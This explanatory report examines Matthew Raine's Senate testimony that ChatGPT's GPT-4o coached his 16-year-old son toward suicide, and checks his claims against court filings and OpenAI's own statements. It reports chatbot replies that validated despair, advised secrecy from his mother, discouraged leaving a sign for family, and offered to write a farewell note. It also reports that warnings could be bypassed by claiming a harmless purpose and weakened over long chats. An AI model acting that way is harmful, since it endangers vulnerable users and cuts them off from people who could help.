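# Matthew Raine's Senate testimony on ChatGPT and the death of his son Adam

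## Who is Matthew Raine, and why did he testify?

On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine, a hotel executive from Orange County, California, testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate. His 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April that year. Raine told the senators that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had spent months coaching Adam toward suicide. OpenAI calls the death a tragedy and denies responsibility for it.

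Early in the first minute of his testimony, Raine said he had come because he and his wife Maria believed that Adam's death was avoidable and that by speaking out they could spare other families the same loss, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

### Adam and his family

In *Written Testimony*, his prepared text for the subcommittee, Raine (2025) described Adam as a boy who threw himself into whatever he loved, including basketball, the martial art Muay Thai and books. Adam's friends knew him as a prankster, and at first they thought the news of his death was another prank. Many of Raine's fondest memories were of talking with Adam in the backyard hot tub about sports, politics and careers. Adam had recently been thinking about medicine. He was the third of four children, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide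 Planning* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), a press release from the parents' lawyers.

The New York Times spoke to the family for an August 2025 report, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*. According to the report, Adam had lost his place on the school basketball team in his first year for disciplinary reasons. In the autumn of 2024 a long-standing illness flared up, and he switched to an online program to finish the school year at home. He began staying up at night and sleeping late. But he also went to the gym with his older brother almost every evening, his grades improved, and he was looking forward to going back to school. Raine and Raine (2025), in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint that opened the parents' lawsuit, add that a grandmother and a dog he loved had recently died.

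Raine told Senator Richard Durbin that for 30 to 45 days before Adam died, Adam had avoided him in ways he never had before. Raine had assumed his son was angry with him, and the behavior looked like a warning only in hindsight. The Times report presents the reasons for Adam's death as impossible to know with certainty. "It's rarely one thing," Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told the newspaper.

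Adam's parents had not suspected ChatGPT. In *Questions for the Record*, his later replies to senators, Raine (2025) wrote that when Adam began to use it, they thought it was "simply a homework helper." That was a fair description at first. According to the parents' complaint, Adam's early questions, from September 2024, were about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War, and in October he used the chatbot to study California's driving rules. He started a paid account in January 2025.

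After Adam's death, his family was not sure he had meant to die. About a week later they got into his phone. Raine expected to find bullying in the text messages, or an online dare that had gone wrong. Instead he found a list of past conversations in the ChatGPT app, and he sat in his office reading them for hours. When Maria, a social worker and therapist, came in to check on him, he told her that Adam had been best friends with ChatGPT. She read the messages too and concluded that ChatGPT had killed her son. The Independent reported that the couple spent ten days going through thousands of messages, the earliest from 1 September 2024. Raine had seen none of the conversations while Adam was alive, so everything he later told the Senate about them came from this reading.

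In the days after Adam's death, his parents set up a foundation in his name to help other families pay for the funerals of children who had died by suicide. After reading his ChatGPT chats, they changed its focus to warning people about chatbots. A friend suggested a lawsuit and introduced them to Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project.

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, blaming them for Adam's death. They asked for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

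### What ChatGPT and GPT-4o are

ChatGPT is a program that answers messages in fluent, conversational language. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by August 2025 the company counted 700 million weekly users. The app runs on a language model, which is software that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Whether a user asks about chemistry or confesses to being lonely, the model builds its reply by repeatedly predicting the next word from the conversation so far.

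Adam used GPT-4o, one of several models that have run ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (13 May 2024), presented the model as a step toward "much more natural human-computer interaction." The "o" stands for "omni" because the model accepts text, sound, images and video. It answers speech in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style and that some users grew attached to it. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers who objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to a newer model. GPT-4o was therefore still in use when Raine asked the Senate for action against it that September. It left ChatGPT for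 good on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI said on its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that outside developers could go on using it.

A homework tool can become a confidant without any change to the software. ChatGPT is available at any hour. Grace Berman, a psychotherapist who works with adolescents, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that part of its appeal is that it never turns anyone away, as people sometimes do (Tuquero, 2025). It can also draw on earlier chats, so a user need not explain everything again, and it tends to agree with what the user says. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who testified alongside Raine, told the senators that chatbots go along with almost anything a user writes, while the adolescent brain is unusually sensitive to social feedback. A teenager who types something private gets a warm answer within seconds, and so has a little less reason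 to talk to a parent or a friend.

OpenAI knew this could happen. In an August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which Tuquero quotes, the company warned that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction." Adam began using ChatGPT regularly the next month.

NPR cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's online safety, in which 72% of teens had tried an AI companion at least once. Nearly one in three used chatbot platforms for social interaction or relationships.

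It is much less clear whether the habit does harm in general. The Times report mentions two studies, though neither can establish what happened to Adam. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, most of the effects they described were good, and some said their suicidal thoughts had stopped. In a randomized study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, but participants largely chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may simply have chatted more.

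### The hearing

Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Durbin, of Illinois, was its senior Democrat. The hearing ran from 2:47 to 4:29 p.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety.

Five witnesses testified under oath. Each had five minutes for an opening statement before senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds. The first was a mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, whose son was living in a residential treatment center. The second was Megan Garcia of Florida, whose son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. Both mothers had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk with role-playing chatbots. Raine spoke third and was the only parent there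 whose case concerned ChatGPT. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media spoke next, followed by Prinstein, who represented the American Psychological Association.

The official record dates the hearing to 16 September, lists Matthew as the only Raine among the witnesses, and names his son as Adam. Maria Raine sat behind her husband and did not testify. Some secondary accounts say both parents testified, perhaps because Matthew wrote and spoke as "we" throughout. Some also date the hearing to 15 September. In Fortune, a photo caption above O'Brien's (2025) Associated Press story, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, mistakenly gives the son's name as Matthew.

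Nobody from the companies testified. Senator Josh Hawley said in his opening remarks that he had invited them, and that he had directly asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send someone. "They don't want any part of this conversation," he said. *ICYMI* (2025), published by Hawley's office the next day, says that Zuckerberg declined. Hawley did not name OpenAI or Altman among those he had invited, so it is uncertain whether Altman had the chance to appear.

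On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a post promising to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and Hawley held up a copy during the session. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company was working on a system to estimate users' ages and would release parental controls by the end of the month.

Raine testified under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime. This is good reason to think that he believed what he said, but it does not show that he was right. At a trial, OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine him, show him other parts of the chats, call their own experts and object when he repeated things he had only read. At the hearing, only senators asked questions, and none disputed his account. Before any witness spoke, Hawley had told the audience that what they were about to hear "is the truth." Hawley, Durbin, Katie Britt and Amy Klobuchar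 questioned Raine, mostly about warning signs and remedies. Raine also had a stake in the matter because he was suing OpenAI, as he mentioned in his statement.

It seems best to assess each part of his testimony separately. Raine described family life and the search of the phone from what he had seen himself. On the chats, he was reporting what he had read, and anyone with the full logs could check his account. The public does not have those logs. OpenAI told Tuquero that the lawsuit uses "selective portions" that need more context, and that the company had given the court complete transcripts under seal. Raine relied on press reports for how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. When he told the senators that ChatGPT "ultimately took his life," he was giving a father's judgment about the cause of Adam's death, which even sworn testimony cannot establish as fact.

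### The documents

People who cite "Raine's testimony" may mean any of several texts:

- The written statement, dated 16 September 2025, is the prepared text, and the fullest account he gave the subcommittee that day. It begins on page 608 of the printed record.
- The oral statement, on page 7, is the shorter version that he delivered under oath.
- The exchanges with senators follow the five opening statements. Here Raine was speaking without a script.
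- The written answers of October 2025, on page 658, are his replies to follow-up questions from Senators Cory Booker and Adam Schiff, neither of whom had attended.
- The printed record, S. Hrg. 119-256, brings all of these together with the other witnesses' material.

Raine's written answers came about five weeks after the hearing. His files are dated 21 October, which matches the date of another witness's answers. Robbie Torney received his questions on 23 September and replied on 21 October (Torney, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*). The printed record took longer. The catalog entry for the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) is dated 23 January 2026 and lists 703 pages.

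Raine's written and oral statements do not match word for word. In the written statement, he mentions that a week passed before the family got into the phone and discusses an interview Altman had given the week before. He left both out of the oral statement but added small details, such as describing Adam's time with ChatGPT as a six-month relationship. The transcript also mistakenly gives the model's name once as "GP-4o" and renders "a matter of months" as "a manner of months." When Hawley asked him roughly what ChatGPT had written in one exchange, Raine paraphrased it from memory, and Hawley then read out the wording. Raine's exact text is in the written statement, while the transcript records what he said aloud under oath.

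In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

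## What did Raine tell the senators, and what did he ask for?

Raine told the senators that ChatGPT began as Adam's homework helper, became his confidant and ended as a "suicide coach." He said it was Adam's closest companion within a few months.

### From homework helper to "suicide coach"

Raine gave the senators few dates, but the parents' complaint gives many. In late autumn 2024, after weeks of questions about schoolwork, Adam asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious. His parents object that the chatbot explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more, but did not suggest that he talk to a professional. Adam also wrote that life had no meaning, but that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded. In December he told the chatbot that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods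 with him from January 2025, and by March he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

Raine told the senators that ChatGPT was "always validating," and in his written answers he gave the December exchange as an example. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in the same thought. He wrote that it then carried on the conversation instead of urging Adam to get help. The complaint quotes more of the reply, which opened by acknowledging how hard such feelings are to share and telling Adam that he was not alone. A counselor might say much of this, but would also be expected to ask how much danger Adam was in and to bring in someone who could help.

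One reply in the complaint, which Raine did not mention to the senators, fits the pattern less well. On 10 March, Adam told ChatGPT how close he had come to acting on his thoughts. It called this active suicidal ideation and said the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

He also said that ChatGPT displaced Adam's family. His main example was its reply when Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his older brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother might love him but knew only the side Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend." Raine told the senators that the brothers were in fact very close. In his written answers, he argued that ChatGPT had set itself above Adam's real family and displaced the people who might have noticed his distress.

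Raine said that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help on his last night, then sent a final message that presented his wish to die as exhaustion rather than weakness. Raine called this an encouraging talk. He also said that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT told him he did not owe it to them to stay alive and offered to write his farewell note. The complaint dates this exchange to five days before Adam's death in one passage and to the day before his death in another. It also quotes more of the exchange, including a line not in Raine's statements in which ChatGPT told Adam that his parents would carry the loss for the rest of their lives.

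### The exchange with Hawley

In Raine's most serious example, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

Hawley asked Raine to confirm the exchange. Raine did, and added, "had it answered differently, I believe Adam would be here today." Hawley then asked for ChatGPT's reply. Speaking from memory, Raine said it had asked Adam to let the chat be "the safe place." Slightly earlier, he said, Adam had complained that his mother had not noticed a visible injury from a previous attempt, and ChatGPT had said it was horrible that the person who should have cared most had not been there for him. When Adam then said he wanted his family to save him, Raine recalled, ChatGPT told him not to let them hurt him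 again.

The complaint supports much of this, but not all of it:

- The chats about the injury and about leaving evidence took place three days apart, on 24 and 27 March. Raine ran them together.
- ChatGPT did write that Adam's pain was invisible to "the one person who should be paying attention." Raine's paraphrase of that message was close.
- "Safe place" was Raine's wording. ChatGPT's phrase was "first place."
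- The line about not letting his family hurt him again is not among the messages that the complaint quotes from these chats. The complaint shortens the replies, so ChatGPT may have written something like it, but the quotation should not be treated as exact.

The complaint contains a message that would have supported Raine's testimony better than the one he misremembered or could not quote exactly. On 27 March, Adam told ChatGPT about a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, minutes before he wrote about leaving evidence. ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. It then offered to help him think through who might be safest to talk to in real life, or to keep the matter between itself and Adam. ChatGPT did mention talking to other people, but it presented secrecy as an equally good choice.

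When Hawley read the "first place" message aloud, he said "this space" meant the one where ChatGPT was urging Adam to take his own life. That goes further than the quoted words, which discourage Adam from alerting his family but do not urge him to die. Raine's interpretation, in his written answers, was that ChatGPT had treated suicidal thoughts as something to share only within the chat.

Raine's belief that a different reply would have saved Adam has some support. Adam had written that he wanted someone to stop him, and he had already tried to get his mother to notice. A reply urging him to go to his parents might have led them to step in that night. But he died 15 days later, and nobody can know what he would have done in between. According to the complaint, he also told ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11, and OpenAI has made his earlier history part of its defense.

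### What he left out of the spoken version

Raine made three points in his written statement that were not in his oral one. The most important for judging ChatGPT's conduct is his claim that it showed Adam "cursory hotline resources" while continuing to help and validate him. Anyone who heard only his opening statement could have concluded that ChatGPT never pointed Adam to a helpline, but Klobuchar noted during questions that, according to his written testimony, it had done so a number of times.

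Schiff asked why these crisis referrals were not enough. Raine replied in his written answers that long conversations about suicide often contained none, that ChatGPT had itself suggested a way around its warnings, and that the warnings eventually stopped. In the complaint, he and Maria acknowledge that when Adam said several times that he was going to end his life, ChatGPT gently suggested each time that he reach out for help. They object that it then kept the conversation going.

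Raine also said in his written statement that OpenAI's systems flagged messages like Adam's internally and that the company didn't alert parents or the authorities. He was more cautious about the flagging in his written answers, where he said "we believe" the systems were flagging Adam's chats.

The last omission was Raine's written statement that Altman, in an interview with Tucker Carlson, had estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Even if the estimate is right, it does not mean that ChatGPT caused those deaths or failed to prevent others. Raine also wrote that OpenAI and Altman "know who these people are," but a company can estimate how many such users there are without being able to identify them.

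### The count of 1,275

Raine said in both statements that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned it 213 times, which is consistent with that ratio.

It is less clear who did the counting. The complaint presents the numbers as something OpenAI's systems tracked, which suggests they are the company's own data, but in his written answers Raine attributed the 1,275 to "our analysis of the chats." Neither document states whether the count covers only the word "suicide" or also "suicidal" and equivalent phrases. The logs that would settle this are sealed.

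The total does show that the subject came up constantly. If nearly all the mentions came between the start of December 2024 and Adam's death, ChatGPT averaged almost ten a day. At that rate, it is unlikely that a safeguard simply missed a few stray conversations.

The ratio shows much less, because chatbots usually write longer messages than their users do, and a single question from Adam could produce a reply that used the word several times. Warnings and refusals contain the word too, as does the name of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, so a chatbot that gave the lifeline's full name in every reply would have a high ratio. In one exchange that the complaint quotes, Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and its one-sentence answer used both "suicidal" and "suicide."

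Testing Raine's claim would require sorting the 1,275 mentions by whether ChatGPT was answering Adam, raising the subject unprompted, directing him toward help, refusing a request, encouraging him or giving him dangerous information. It would also help to know how many words each side wrote. Raine told Schiff that the count showed the product was built to keep Adam talking, but a word count cannot show what a product was built to do.

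### What he asked for

Raine ended his statement with "one request." He asked OpenAI and Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or, if they could not, to withdraw GPT-4o immediately. No company could probably guarantee the safety of a chatbot that millions of people use, so in practice he was asking for withdrawal. OpenAI did not withdraw the model until five months later.

He asked for more when Britt invited each witness to name one thing that AI companies or Congress should do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Raine called parental controls the "very, very minimum" and said that ChatGPT had lacked them. But he also did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam. He wanted "some sense of morality" built into these systems, so that they would treat suicide and self-harm as bad instead of taking a neutral position or worse.

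He was sure that OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics, though he did not say which. The comparison suggests that a company can make a chatbot refuse a subject, but a suicidal teenager may never mention suicide, and such messages are harder to recognize.

Klobuchar asked what developers should do about young users. Raine questioned whether young people needed AI companionship at all, then said that at minimum a chatbot should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor "whatsoever." He repeated this in his written answers to Booker, arguing that such conversations replace people who could intervene.

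This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a different answer would have saved Adam. A chatbot that only refused to discuss suicide would have given Adam no answer when he wrote that he wanted his family to stop him. The two positions are compatible if the chatbot ends the discussion by sending the teenager to a person, or alerts one itself. Raine seems to have wanted something like this, since he complained that OpenAI never contacted the family. But when Booker asked how a system for notifying parents should work, Raine did not propose a design.

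He also asked Congress to have Altman testify about what OpenAI knew and whether he believed GPT-4o was safe. He wanted lawmakers to enforce transparency, penalize companies that put children at risk, and require the safety testing that OpenAI "chose to skip." In his September statements, he had made the weaker claim that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week. Booker also asked about banning contract terms that force disputes into private arbitration. Raine did not explicitly endorse a ban, but wrote that no company should be able to use fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children.

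Raine also opposed any law that would stop states from regulating AI. He told Senator Klobuchar that the technology was too dangerous and had moved too fast for such a law.

### What Congress has done

None of the bills that senators promoted at the hearing had become law by the summer of 2026, and none appears to have done so since. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only one measure that Congress had enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law four months before Raine testified.

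Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act in his opening remarks and introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Hawley as co-sponsor. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, endorsed it.

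PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The person suing would still have to prove that the product caused the harm, which is the hardest part of a case about a suicide. The Raines brought their product liability claims under existing California law.

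The bill has made little progress. Senators Peter Welch, who had attended the hearing, and Angus King signed on in March 2026. In June, WTF Vote's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it.

Hawley told the hearing that he had already introduced a bill to let victims and their parents sue AI companies. He did not name it, so its status is hard to establish. It cannot have been the AI LEAD Act, which had not yet been introduced.

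Senator Hawley's chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, has gone further. He introduced it on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose to all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. Senator Britt, who had asked Raine for his one wish, is a lead sponsor, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

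The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026, the last step recorded in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*. That makes a bill available for a floor vote but does not schedule one. K-12 Dive reported that a companion bill was introduced in the House on the day of the committee vote. Civil liberties and privacy groups have objected that some of the language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

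The GUARD Act might not have covered what Raine described. Hawley's office defines companions as systems that simulate relationships or emotional interactions, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant. Coverage would depend largely on whether a court looked at how OpenAI described ChatGPT or at how ChatGPT behaved with Adam. The criminal penalties might not have applied either, because validating a teenager's despair and advising secrecy may not amount to soliciting self-harm. The bill also does not include the complete ban on discussing self-harm with minors that Raine wanted, and its main protections do not extend to adults.

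At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested adding chatbot measures to the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty of care toward children. A Senate committee unanimously approved the act on 5 August 2026. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the House had passed its own bill, so the two chambers still had to settle the differences between them.

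Raine opposed overriding state AI laws, but a draft Senate bill under negotiation in September 2026 would do that, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Raine might well have welcomed that blocking power, since he wanted GPT-4o off the market.

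## Does the record support his claims about GPT-4o's design and safeguards?

Raine wanted GPT-4o off the market because he believed that OpenAI had rushed its testing, built it to hold people's attention and ignored warnings from its own systems. The record best supports his related claim that the safeguards could fail in long conversations, which OpenAI admitted. Several of his other claims are stronger than the evidence in their sources.

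### One week of testing

In his written statement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Raine said public reporting confirmed that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat Google. The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post anonymously that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A representative of the testing team agreed that the schedule was "squeezed" but said a week had been enough. The team had rehearsed, and OpenAI had a fallback plan to launch an earlier version, already tested, if the results were alarming. A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners."

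The link to Google comes from a Fortune article by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said safety teams had nine days, people worked more than 20 hours a day, and OpenAI chose 13 May because Google's developer conference was on the 14th. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time, and she told them the date could not move. The safety staff had not finished or verified all the tests by launch, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

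The press did report that testing was rushed into about a week and that OpenAI was racing Google, but neither article says that OpenAI had planned months of testing. That claim also appears in the *First Amended Complaint*, the October 2025 revision of the lawsuit by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC. The complaint attributes it to unnamed "reports." Raine's later claim that OpenAI "chose to skip" safety testing is wrong if he meant that it did none.

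A bigger problem with using this episode to explain Adam's death is that the rushed tests in the Post's report were for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Months of these tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager. The closest category was persuasion, meaning how well the model changes people's minds, and even a high score there would not have shown that it deepened despair. One of Fortune's sources said that after the launch a researcher thought GPT-4o might deserve a "high" persuasion rating, which would have ruled out a release under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI blamed the higher scores on a flaw in the later tests, and its *GPT-4o System Card* rates persuasion as borderline medium.

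### Altman's "low stakes"

Raine told the senators that on the day Adam died, Altman said OpenAI should release AI systems to the world and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low." Raine asked, "low stakes for who?"

Altman did say this, on stage at the TED conference on 11 April 2025. According to the longer quotation in the amended complaint, he was answering a question about safety researchers who had left OpenAI. He said that the stakes rise as AI becomes more powerful, and that the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them step by step. By "low" he meant low compared with what comes later. He was not talking about suicide, and the date is a coincidence.

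Raine's question is still a good one. Altman described a company learning about dangers from members of the public, who had not necessarily agreed to that role. It makes no difference to a 16-year-old in crisis that a future model might endanger more people.

### Was it built to hold attention?

When Schiff asked why he thought so, Raine wrote that ChatGPT had remembered personal details, copied Adam's feelings and way of speaking, and constantly validated him. He also pointed out that Adam's conversations grew longer as he became more vulnerable.

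OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on, according to Edelson PC. A model can mirror a user without any special feature, because predicting a fitting reply to a sad, intimate message tends to produce something sad and intimate. The tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, comes partly from training in which people rate a model's answers, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

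The amended complaint quotes OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI was explaining an update that it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, and withdrew within days. The admission therefore does not describe the version Adam used, though the episode shows that OpenAI could make its model more flattering without intending to.

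Raine's evidence about ChatGPT's effect on Adam is stronger than his evidence about OpenAI's intent. According to Edelson PC, Adam used ChatGPT for under an hour a day in December 2024, about a quarter of what his use reached by March. The product may have drawn him in, or he may have turned to it more as he got worse, or both. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would let ChatGPT act like a friend for people who wanted that, and "not because we are usage-maxxing." Internal records of what OpenAI measured and rewarded when it trained GPT-4o would be much better evidence of its intent than a post by its chief executive.

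### Did OpenAI remove its rules on self-harm?

The parents' lawyers make a more specific argument about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. They say ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but that OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch. They say OpenAI then took self-harm off its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died.

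Raine's dates are right, but the published texts do not fully support his other claims. The original 2022 guidelines called for refusing requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." That wording does not clearly cover a person who admits to feeling suicidal without requesting such content.

The May 2024 version, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), contains a flat rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm." The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" comes later, among defaults that rank below the rules, and the next sentence refers back to the ban. The lawyers describe the opposite order. The May version also instructs the model to ask when a request is markedly unclear, though the lawyers write that the launch rules forbade it to ask what a user intended. The February 2025 version does ban asking about intent to decide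 whether to refuse, but in a section on illicit behavior.

It is also doubtful that the May Model Spec shaped GPT-4o at launch. OpenAI wrote in the document that it had not yet used the Spec in its current form, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, although parts came from earlier training guidance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* called it a first draft that would guide future models. Later updates to GPT-4o may have followed it more closely.

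The February version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), repeats the ban word for word and gives it the highest level of authority, so no user or outside developer can override it. It is still a ban, although the lawyers are right that it sits in a section about risky situations rather than the one on disallowed content. The wording about staying in the conversation became stronger, changing from "should not" to "should never." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the whole revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom, with guardrails still in place against real harm.

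A model can follow instructions both to keep talking and to avoid enabling self-harm, though the lawyers call them contradictory. A crisis counselor, for example, stays on the line while refusing to help a caller die. In the February text, OpenAI marks as wrong a reply in which the chatbot tells a suicidal user that it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

A better criticism is that the Spec relied mainly on the conversation itself to protect users. It told the model to advise people to seek help but gave it no way to hand a user over to a human. In an example about someone frightened by a stranger outside their home, the chatbot contacts the police, and OpenAI marks that reply as "overstepping."

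In the February text, OpenAI also told the model not to normalize harmful behavior or pretend to know what a user is going through. ChatGPT told Adam it had "seen it all." If the quoted chats are accurate, they are stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to make GPT-4o follow these rules than that the rules called for those replies.

### Flagged messages

ChatGPT is several models working together, as Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* explains. Alongside the model that writes the replies, OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that score how likely a message is to involve self-harm, violence or another category. The company decides what score triggers a flag and what the flag does, which could be blocking a reply, showing a helpline, alerting a human reviewer or nothing.

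Edelson PC counts 377 flagged messages in Adam's chats. Of these, 181 scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph Adam sent, which the lawyers say showed clear preparations, scored 0%.

The lawyers present these figures as recorded by OpenAI's systems while Adam was typing. But they attribute some scores to the Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to score text and images. The family had Adam's chats, so the lawyers may have run them through the tool afterward. If so, the figures show that OpenAI had the technology to recognize the danger, but not that its systems raised an alert at the time. OpenAI's own logs would show what its systems recorded during the chats.

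A single flag would be a poor reason to call someone's parents, because even at 99.8% accuracy, the highest figure the lawyers cite, a system would make two million mistakes in every billion messages. Hundreds of flags on one account over four months, with the number rising nearly every month, are much harder to dismiss. A system that checked the whole account should have caught the danger, even though the last photograph alone would not have revealed it.

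Raine was right that OpenAI did not call the authorities in self-harm cases. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published the day the parents sued, says the company was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI also had no parental alerts at the time. The privacy concern is serious, since people who fear a visit from the police may stop confiding in anyone. But it is less persuasive when the user is 16, and the parents' lawyers say ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

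### More than 100 crisis referrals

Raine told Schiff that ChatGPT "often did not refer Adam to crisis resources." In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's count and Raine's account can both be true. About 100 referrals between the start of December and Adam's death would average less than one a day, and by the end he was sending more than 300 messages on some days. Even if every referral had answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, well over 200 would have received none. OpenAI's count also does not show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. Raine says it kept talking, and that Adam could end the warnings by claiming a harmless purpose.

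A large number of referrals can even count against the company, because if a chatbot has told someone 100 times to get help, telling them probably isn't working. But the referrals also contradict any suggestion that ChatGPT simply ignored the danger, and one of them could have worked.

### Why long conversations weakened the safeguards

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke the company's rules.

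The likely reason is that the model predicts each reply from the conversation so far. When a conversation opens with a message about suicide, safety training largely determines the reply. After hundreds of messages, the model is also continuing an established relationship that includes a familiar tone, private jokes and earlier concessions, so a sudden refusal no longer fits the pattern. Safety training that relies mainly on short examples would not prepare a model well for this.

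OpenAI's own test results also lend some support to Raine's claims about GPT-4o's safeguards. According to Edelson PC, the August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 gave GPT-4o a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The law firm infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single prompts when it first tested the model. If the firm is right, the design of the tests mattered more than whether testing took one week or several months. The lower score does not mean that a quarter of real conversations produced unsafe responses, since a benchmark is not a random sample of what people write.

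The lawyers nevertheless call the focus on long conversations a distraction. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, which safeguards weakening over time cannot explain.

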